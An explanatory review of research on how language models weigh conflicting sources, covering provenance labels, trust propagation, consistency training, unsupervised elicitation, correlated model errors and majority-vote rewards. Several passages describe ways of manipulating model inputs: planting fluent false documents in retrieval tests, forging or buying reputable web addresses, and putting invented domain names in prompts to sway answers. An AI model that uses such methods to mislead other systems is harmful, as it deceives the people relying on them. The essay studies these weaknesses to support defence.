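Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, connect documents in a network. A small language model reads pairs of documents and marks whether they support or contradict each other. The software then looks for trust scores $\tau$, between 0 and 1, that make this sum as small as possible:

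$$\sum_{\text{support}} w_{ij}(\tau_i-\tau_j)^2 + \sum_{\text{conflict}} w_{ij}(\tau_i+\tau_j-1)^2 + \lambda\sum_{\text{rated}}(\tau_i-y_i)^2$$

The first part pulls the scores of supporting documents together, and the second pushes the scores of conflicting documents apart. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the software's confidence in each link. In the last part, $y_i$ is close to 1 for documents that users' feedback marks as reliable and close to 0 for those it marks as unreliable. $\lambda$ sets how much this feedback counts.

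Without the last part, the scores for the five bridge pages would have no single solution. Giving the three pages with 1931 a score of 0.9 and the other two 0.1 makes the sum zero, but so does the reverse, or giving every page 0.5. If a reader who has seen the plaque marks one of the 1932 pages as reliable, that single rating gives both 1932 pages a high score and the other three a low one, however many copies of the error there are. A reader who believes the guidebook can just as easily reverse the scores, so the method depends on some raters knowing the answer.

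Li and Chen tested the system with six language models on 300 questions from each of three standard collections. For half the questions, they planted fluent documents that supported a false answer. The system found more reliable documents and gave more correct answers than the methods they compared it with, even when the feedback was sparse or partly wrong. However, two of the three collections lacked source information, so the researchers invented sources for the documents. They put true and planted documents in separate groups and set the system to expect similar reliability within a group. Real websites mix true and false claims, which would make the task harder.

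Developers can also use labelled examples to learn which language model to trust. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program on about 3,200 questions with known answers to choose among the responses of three small open models. On 800 new questions, the program's accuracy was 8.1 percentage points higher than a majority vote and 4.6 points higher than the best single model, so the majority vote was 3.5 points worse than the best model alone. But the program needs known answers to learn from, and for an obscure bridge, somebody would first have to find them.

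## Telling a model where its text came from

A developer who has found that one website is nearly always right can include its pages in the corpus more often. The training text still doesn't show which pages came from that website, because developers normally remove the web address, author and date before pretraining. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) write in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that such details are "systematically discarded".

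An encyclopedia article and a forum joke reach the model as the same kind of plain text. The model can learn to treat them differently only from their wording, which helps little when a chatbot's mistakes are fluently written. Several groups have therefore tried keeping some information about where a text came from, called provenance, in the training data.

### A marker for useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store when most of its training text is of little use. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and described them in sentences built from templates. They trained models from scratch and calculated how many bits of information about these people each model had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training,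 and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

Next, the researchers mixed these biographies with junk text. Seven-eighths of the tokens now described other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that most never came up. After 100 appearances of each useful fact, the models had stored as little as a twentieth of what they stored without the junk. Even after 1,000 appearances, they had stored less than models trained without the junk had after 100.

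Adding one extra token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 appearances, the models matched the undiluted ones trained on 100. Nobody told the models what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect on real web pages.

However, the junk biographies were as true as the useful ones, and differed only in that their facts hardly ever came up again. When the junk repeatedly described just 1,000 people, it did no harm. The token therefore marked text whose facts recur, which would include text repeating a guidebook's mistake that hundreds of websites have copied.

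### Web addresses in pretraining

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real web pages by putting each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The training loss covered only the page's text, so the model could use the name as a clue but wasn't trained to predict it. They left the names out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work on prompts without them.

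Without that final stage, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with domain names throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests when the prompts contained no domain names, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining. With it, the average rose to 56.7%. The labelled version reached that score with 160 billion tokens, a third fewer than the 240 billion that ordinary pretraining needed.

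Two further tests make it doubtful that the model had learned which websites to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7%. A random string still groups pages from the same site, so the model could have learned from those pages how far to trust each string. But labels such as "technology leader biography", which give the topic but not the website, did almost as well, at 56.6%. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model gives priority to useful sites or merely organises the material better.

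TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, was one of the ten tests. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, a difference of about 27 questions in a single training run. Ordinary pretraining on more data reached 37.8%, so there is little sign of a special benefit for truthfulness.

Later experiments show that the gains depend on the label and on the prompt. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and put the full web address in front of 90% of the text. After 60 billion tokens, the labelled model did as well as an unlabelled one after 100 billion. But at 100 billion tokens, the labelled model's average score was only about one percentage point higher. The advantage also appeared only when the prompt contained five worked examples. Without examples, the two models scored 46.9% and 46.7%. The researchers could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' recipe,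 possibly because they used different data and tests.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation for the effect of prompt length. The researchers used artificial languages so that they knew the hidden features of each text. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring those features from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was long. Presumably they got less practice at inferring the features because the labels supplied them. This matters for factual questions because a question such as when a bridge opened is usually only one line long.

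Scores for a page's educational quality made no difference in Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's experiments, which rounded the scores to three levels. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found in *Beyond URLs* (2025) that a finer scale did help. With the finer scores, a model again needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Detailed descriptions of topic and format reduced the requirement to 80 billion, but coarse categories did not reduce it. Giving the model both the web address and the finer quality score sped up early learning, but the benefit had disappeared by the end of training.

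At least one developer has used labels in training a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose pretraining documents each begin with their type, language, subject area and source. The loss initially covered both these labels and the document text, but later in training it covered only the text.

These pretraining studies all measured how fast models learn or how well they do on general tests. None examined which of two conflicting claims a model accepts after training on text labelled with its source.

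### The right fact for the right country

Some claims conflict only because they are true in different places. The question "Which agency releases census numbers?" has a different answer in every country, and a model that has learned them all may give everybody the most common one. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether labelling training text by source helps a model give the locally correct answer. They trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without the web address, country and continent in front of each article. They then tested the models on 1,700 questions, each asked for two countries with different answers. A model succeeded on a question if its preference moved towards the locally correct answer for both countries.

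| Model size | Country named only in the prompt | Country named in training and in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Labels in training therefore helped with about 30 more questions in the smaller model and 47 more in the larger one. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that the benefit grows with model size, which is true in percentage points, but relative to the unlabelled models it shrinks from 29% to 13%. The larger model without training labels also did far better than the smaller one with them. The prompt must also include the user's country. Otherwise the model receives the same question twice, with nothing to indicate that the answer should differ.

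Dates could help with stale answers in a similar way. A model that reads "2024" above one article on Missouri's elections and "2026" above another has a better chance of learning which races belong to which year. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues describe earlier work that used time labels to direct a model towards a chosen year, and other work that trained separate parts of a system on different periods and used the part that matched the question's date. Date labels would help a model pick out the newest information it has, but they could not supply information about anything that happened after the corpus was collected.

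### Training a model to name its source

Provenance can also let a person check a model's answer. Nobody knows which page GPT-3 learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from, and the model could not have identified it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to cite the document it had learned a fact from.

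Researchers wrote 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then trained it to answer questions about half of them and cite its sources. They tested it on the other half.

Citation accuracy depended heavily on the identifier's position. With one identifier at the beginning or end of a document, the model was poor at citing sources outside the practice set. With an identifier after every sentence, it answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and for 47.3% of those its first choice of source was right. A model trained without identifiers answered 80.9% correctly. But the repeated identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and worsened the model's predictions of ordinary prose. A version with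 less overhead placed the identifier once, at the end, and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. This also worked reasonably well.

Khalifa and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from the shuffled copies the method needed, so the model never had to choose between sources. For the ten mentions of the bridge, a perfect version of the method could name a page that gives 1931. That would help a reader find the mistake if the page showed where its own date came from.

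### Learning to absorb claims with a reliable tag

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment closest to teaching a model whom to believe. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag and "xyz" is the alias. Questions and answers described the person behind the alias, for example by stating that xyz was a queen.

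One tag always introduced correct definitions, which matched the answers, and another always introduced wrong ones. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn the difference only from how well each tag's definitions agreed with the rest of the training text.

In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but without any questions. When the researchers then asked it about these aliases, its answers matched the definitions more often when those had the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, and was first noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

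When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two tags grew, but definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. They also don't know for certain why the effect occurs, and they have not shown it with the data developers use for real models.

In a further, more worrying test, the researchers made the tags right only 95% of the time, so a few wrong definitions carried the reliable tag and a few correct ones carried the unreliable tag. The model absorbed these wrong definitions more than the correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted the wrong definitions. The reliable tag therefore made occasional mistakes harder to correct.

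Reliability in this experiment meant agreement with other training text, so sites that share a popular mistake could earn a better reputation than sites that get it right, as they can in truth discovery. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model because they look consistent.

### Source labels when documents disagree

A retrieval system can also tell a model where text came from by showing each document's source next to it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models respond to such labels. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, building or organisation that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to choose between the two values. The researchers measured how much adding a source to each table changed the probability of an answer. They also invented the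 sources, so that the models' associations with real newspapers or agencies would not affect the results.

Government agencies generally had the most influence, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media accounts last. In 11 of the 13 models, agencies and newspapers both had more influence than either individuals or social media accounts. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had more influence.

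Repetition reversed this order. When the researchers showed a social media account's table twice and the government's once, the probability of the account's answer rose by an average of 30 percentage points, and every model now favoured it. Separate copies from two accounts had a similar effect (34 points). But when a single table credited both accounts, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's answer. The number of times the claim appeared in the prompt therefore mattered far more than the number of sources making it. A careful reader would give more weight to two sources than to one source quoted twice.

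Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the problem, but usually not enough. The researchers then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities whether or not a table was repeated, and also prompted it to consider credibility. When a table with no source competed with one from a government agency, the effect of repeating the unsourced table fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for the government table when neither table was repeated also weakened, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

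In this test, software could have deleted the duplicate tables. Real web pages repeat one another in different words, which makes copies harder to remove, and the researchers don't know whether their training would work on such pages. The models also had to pick an answer without first reasoning through the evidence.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, included models that reason before answering. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each with a matching web address. The prompts told the models being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the failure rates for fan fiction, alone or alongside a Britannica article.

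| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone instead of declining | Failed to give Britannica's figure when the two conflicted | Used a detail from the fan fiction in a factual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The last three models, which reason before answering, were much better than GPT-4o at settling a direct conflict. But when nothing contradicted the story, nearly all the models repeated it, even though they could rank the sources correctly when asked separately. In one case, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source" and then included the story's invented grant programme in its summary.

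Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates don't describe today's chatbots. The test of fan fiction alone is also rather strict, because it counts any answer as a failure. But it does separate two abilities, since a model may be able to identify what a label implies about a source and still not use that information in its answer.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test of whether models mention that their documents disagree. It used 100 disputed questions, such as "Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique?", with web pages on both sides. Another model broke each answer into separate claims and compared every claim with every page. The main score is the share of claims that at least one page supports and at least one contradicts, so a lower score is better. A claim that acknowledges both sides can count as supported by all the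 pages.

GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.51, GPT-5.4 Nano 0.53 and the open model Qwen3-32B 0.54, so about half of what they wrote ignored evidence in the pages they were given. Asking for a balanced answer barely helped. The strongest version of that request lowered Mini's score to 0.50 and raised Qwen's to 0.56.

Admitting a disagreement is useful, but it doesn't settle who is right. A second score in the paper even favours the majority. For each claim, it divides the number of contradicting pages by the number of pages that either support or contradict it:

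$$\frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

Suppose a system fetches five pages about the bridge. Three give the wrong year, 1931, and two give the correct one, 1932. The answer "1931" scores 0.4 (2/5) and "1932" scores 0.6 (3/5). Lower is better, so the wrong answer gets the better score. "Most pages give 1931, but two give 1932" would score 0, and would be the best answer until somebody found out where the two dates came from.

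### Accurate labels on wrong claims

A label identifies who published a claim, which is only indirect evidence that the claim is true. If 95% of a site's claims are true, its label gives a model good reason to accept most of them but no way to identify the false ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' test with imperfect tags suggests that a model might absorb the false claims more readily because of the label.

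Model-written text makes this worse because it can change a site's accuracy without changing its address. Suppose careful staff write half of a trusted site's pages, which are 99% accurate, and a chatbot writes the other half, which are 90% accurate. A model that learns one reputation for the whole site will treat every page as about 94.5% accurate, so it will rely too much on the chatbot's pages and too little on the staff's. This could already be happening, since Visokay and colleagues found model-written text even on .gov and .edu sites. Labeling those pages separately would help, but that depends on publishers disclosing their use of models or on detectors that often fail.

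People can also forge labels. A web address is fairly hard to fake in a training corpus, because the crawler records where it found each page. But anyone can buy an expired address with a good reputation, as the new publisher of CGS.org did. Names and dates on the page are even easier to invent.

When asking a model a question, a user can type any address into the prompt. Gao and colleagues found that putting www.factmonster.com, a real trivia site, in front of the questions in a common-sense test raised their model's score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of the forum 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. Made-up addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com worked too. In these prompts, the address acted as a request for a certain kind of answer rather than identifying the source of a document. Schuster and colleagues' models also gave more weight to government agencies that did not exist.

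Even accurate labels may not reveal copying, because nine websites that took the year 1931 from the same guidebook would have labels with nine different addresses. A label on the claim itself, such as "copied from the guidebook" or "read from the plaque on the bridge", would be much more useful. With such labels, the two worlds in the earlier argument would no longer produce the same corpus, so a model could in principle infer which one it was in. But few web pages include this information, and a chatbot can falsely claim to have read a plaque as easily as it can make up a date.

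## Checking claims against one another

If a chatbot says in one conversation that a bridge opened in 1931 and in another that it opened in 1932, at least one answer is wrong. A reader can tell this without looking up the correct date or knowing where either answer came from. Software can search for many such contradictions, because language models are often better at judging how two statements relate than whether either is true. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but can work it out when the prompt includes the years of his birth and death.

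A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. To correct the error, a developer needs a way to choose between the answers, and methods that use no outside information have to rely on the model's own probabilities.

### Training on the consequences of a claim

Deductive closure training starts from a statement, which can come from the model itself. The model writes further statements that follow from it or contradict it, and estimates the probability that each one is true. Software then finds the most probable way of marking the statements true or false that is consistent with the logical links between them. The researchers train the model on the result.

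Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the bridge opened in 1931, and 0.8 that steel for its final span arrived in January 1932. They can't both be true. The probability that the opening date is true and the delivery false is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while the probability of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The software therefore rejects 1931, even though the model had rated that year more likely than not. But if the model had given the delivery a probability of only 0.5, the software would have kept 1931 and marked the delivery as false, even though it really happened.

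Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and other things. Starting from the model's own statements, they raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, it reached 77.5%. Some of the gain probably came from practice at the task, because ordinary training on 20 labelled claims also raised accuracy to 77.2%. The accuracy of these trained versions varied by several points between runs, so the contribution of each step is uncertain.

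Another test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model accepted both claims in 34.4% of pairs before training and 19.2% afterwards. Part of this fall came from the model rejecting more claims overall. The paper's accuracy figures imply that it rejected both in about 28% of pairs after training, up from 18%. It judged both correctly in 49.6%, up from 36.8%.

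The paper also proves that a simplified version of the method, without the consistency check, improves the answer to a question if two conditions hold. The model's answers to related questions must usually be right, and seeing a right one must make the correct answer to the original question sufficiently more likely. For example, if 80% of the related answers are right, seeing a right one must raise the probability of the correct answer by at least a quarter. A popular misconception could easily fail the first condition, because the claims that go with it are often popular too. Akyürek and colleagues warn that their method may perpetuate some invented facts, and that someone could use it to train a model on falsehoods that are consistent with one another.

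### Searching for truth inside a model

Another approach examines a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which gives a model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe converts the activations for each version into a probability that the answer is right. The software adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

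$$(p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}-1)^2+\min(p_{\text{yes}},\,p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second part discourages the probe from giving both answers 0.5. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. The method assumes that few features of the activations other than truth fit this pattern.

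Contrast-consistent search trains a probe on a model's internal activations to give the answers "Yes" and "No" confident probabilities that sum to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can meet this objective perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For instance, it could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question contains the word "bridge", and do the opposite otherwise. Its loss would be zero, the best possible, though its answers would have no connection to truth.

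The theorem shows only that such probes can exist, so the researchers tested which ones the method finds. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of them identified the added word perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of Alice, supposedly an expert on film reviews. The probes then predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive or negative.

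A model could also represent a popular belief about a bridge internally. A probe that tracked what most writers say about the bridge would be perfectly consistent and would give 1931.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem with internal coherence maximisation. Their software labels a whole set of claims as true or false, and looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. It tries to maximise

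$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims})-I$$

where $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$, $I$ counts the logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

The software starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this creates, such as two different answers to one question both marked true. It keeps the new label if the score rises, and sometimes keeps it when the score falls so that the search doesn't get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

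The table shows how accurately models judged answers to TruthfulQA questions and solutions to school math problems after training on labels from different sources. The last row gives the best result from contrast-consistent search, which leaves the model unchanged.

| Source of labels | TruthfulQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| Internal coherence maximisation | 90.9% | 77.0% |
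| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% |
| None (contrast-consistent search) | 63.0% | 67.0% |

When asked directly, the pretrained models often did no better than guessing. They therefore seem to have learned much more about which answers were right than their ordinary output showed. The TruthfulQA result may overstate this, because the questions had been public for years and the true answers were longer and more hedged, which could also help the model predict the labels.

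Removing the rule against contradictions made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. Most of the improvement came from the model's ability to predict one label from the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers the explanation that such methods in effect choose the behaviour the pretrained model rates most likely. They can bring out what the model learned in pretraining, but can't add facts, such as a date, that it never learned. In a test designed to be impossible, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

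Later tests found problems even where the model probably had the information. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including contrast-consistent search and a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute. When they added a note to mathematics problems saying that somebody agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

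Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed right answer, as about arithmetic. They did not test internal coherence maximisation itself, so it may do better. But developers want such methods mainly for questions without reliable labels, where they might not notice a failure like this.

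### When two models accept the same falsehood

A developer can also ask a second model to check the first. This fails when both accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues show how often that happens. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

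Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. The table shows how much the second opinion is worth.

| Correlation between mistakes | False claims both accept | Better model's mistakes that the other rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

Neither model's accuracy changes from row to row, yet the check goes from catching nine mistakes in ten to catching none.

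Using a checker from a different model family helps less than one might expect. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, it lowered the correlation, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair than to assume that models from different families make different mistakes.

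Measuring the errors that two models share normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues obtain a partial measurement without this knowledge by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. The proportion of pairs in which this happens is therefore a lower bound on their shared errors.

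Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each containing a true claim and a false one that contradicts it, and both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the contradictions reveal six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, which makes their verdicts consistent. These verdicts would be correct if the false claim were true and the true claim false. Nothing in the verdicts can show that they are wrong, for the same reason that a corpus can't be used to distinguish two worlds that would both have produced it.

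The proportion of shared errors that contradictions reveal varies a lot. For the models' ordinary answers, it was 30% to 78% on three of the datasets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, it was 5% to 77% across four datasets, compared with 20% to 98% for probes trained on only one claim. Training on both claims makes a probe more likely to answer consistently, even when it is wrong, so there are fewer contradictions to find.

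Shared errors are common in much larger collections of models too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another test, where most questions had ten options, the figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

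Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. When some models graded the others, a model tended to give weaker ones inflated scores because it marked wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistakes. Because models share errors, the errors in text from several chatbots may also vary less than those in text from the same number of people.

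### What voting adds

The simplest form of voting is to ask one model the same question many times and take its most common answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a university course. GPT-4.1 was tested on difficult science questions with four options. In 77% of cases, it gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated itself less, but its majority answers were slightly more accurate. Both models are well behind today's leading ones, but a model's consistent answers can still reflect a misconception.

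Panels of different models should do better, provided that their mistakes differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 votes. Adding any number of judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

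Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. By that standard, the majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges. Weighting the votes by each judge's known accuracy raised the panel's score by 0.2 points. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates accuracy without labels, lowered it to 70.7%.

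By the same formula, ten human annotators were worth about four to six votes. The comparison may favor people, because human annotators also supplied the answers treated as correct, and some of the sentences were ambiguous.

No voting rule can recover the right answer if every model gives a wrong one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions, correlations between pairs understate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 how often every model is wrong. Even a developer who tests every pair could therefore underestimate how often the whole panel fails.

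Panels of models from different developers help when wrong answers vary. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Choosing the model's most common answer solved 11 problems. Choosing with the help of four models from different developers, each of which had solved the problem separately, solved 17. On difficult science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points, within the margin of error.

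The difference fits with how often the models shared a wrong answer. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 3% of the science questions, and 14% of the questions in a broader test with ten options. Asking for an exact date instead of offering a few choices might make accidental agreement rarer, but models that had all learned a date from the same guidebook would still give the same date.

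Past results can also show which models to trust. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models on yes-or-no questions about events. Weighting the models with a statistical formula fitted to 160 resolved questions gave better forecasts on 94 newer ones than any single model or simple average. However, this method relies on the 160 known outcomes, which came from outside the models. The models also remained substantially less accurate than the traders on a prediction market.

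### Training on the majority answer

A panel's mistake affects one answer, but a developer can make a mistake permanent by rewarding a model during post-training whenever it gives the most common answer. At first, these rewards can be surprisingly accurate even if the most common answer is often wrong. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is wrong every time, with two answers that match and eight that all differ. The two matching answers wrongly earn a reward, but the other eight correctly earn nothing, so 80% of the rewards are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites an experiment in which only 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

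That advantage can disappear as training makes the model's answers more alike. In one experiment cited in the review, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 training steps, while the measured reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline. In another experiment, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more frequent, and so more likely to win the next vote. False majorities were also much more common on harder questions. Collecting more votes doesn't necessarily help. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training collapsed sooner with 16 or more answers per question.

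Majority rewards can lead to much the same training as verified rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that this depends on whether the errors in the rewards have something in common across a batch of questions. Scattered errors should largely cancel out, but errors that push the model in the same direction should not. A mixed panel of models may therefore be a safer source of rewards than the majority of the model's own answers, at least on subjects where different models' wrong answers scatter, as they did on Liu's competition problems.

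Even a poor outside check can help. *Checking the Checkers* reports that votes weighted by a checking tool led to better models than plain majority votes in all 15 comparisons, although only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were right. Methods for stabilising training without outside information delayed the collapse, but could not correct a majority that was consistently wrong.

In the bridge example, the outcome depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed. If it usually gives the correct year, 1932, but sometimes gives 1929 or 1934, a vote will remove the wrong years, and training on consistent answers probably will too. If it learned 1931 from nine copies of a guidebook, the same methods will favour 1931 and may train the model to reject both 1932 and the late steel delivery. It would then contradict itself less often, so a later consistency check would be less likely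 to find the error. A developer planning to train for consistency should therefore measure the contradictions first and keep a record of the rejected answers, in case later evidence shows that one of them was right.

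## Evidence from outside the text

If every mention of a bridge's opening year goes back to one guidebook, evidence that could correct the year has to come from somewhere else, such as the council's archive. A historian who looks up the bridge there acts as a verifier, which is anything that tests an output and accepts or rejects it. A program, a measurement or another model can also be a verifier.

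Two worlds may produce the same corpus but different entries in the archive. Suppose a developer asks the historian whether the bridge opened in 1932, and the historian's answers are right 95% of the time. The historian says yes with probability 95% in world B, where the bridge opened that year, and 5% in world A, where it opened in 1931. The sum of a model's chances of being right in the two worlds was earlier limited to 1 + $d$, where $d$ measures how much the evidence differs between them. The historian's answer raises $d$ from 0 to 0.9, so the limit rises from 1 to 1.9. A second language model trained only on the same corpus would output "yes" equally often in both worlds, so the limit would stay at 1.

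Le observes that every remedy for model collapse that works brings in information from outside the loop. But that information helps only if it bears on what successive models are losing. In one of Le's tests on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, a filter used a separate sample of Darwin's writing only to judge how probable model-written text was, and kept the most probable text. After 12 generations, the corpus had 2% of its original rarer words, compared with 20% when software picked text at random.

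### How good a verifier has to be

A verifier can make mistakes and still be useful. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a model that answers questions with two possible answers and is wrong with probability $p$. The verifier keeps a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$, and a new model trains on what is left. With unlimited data, the new model gets everything right if

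$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

In other words, more correct answers than wrong ones must survive the selection. Suppose the first model is wrong 70% of the time, and the verifier keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 270 correct and 210 wrong ones survive, so the new model learns the right rule. If the verifier kept half of the wrong answers, 350 would survive, and according to the theory the new model would get everything wrong.

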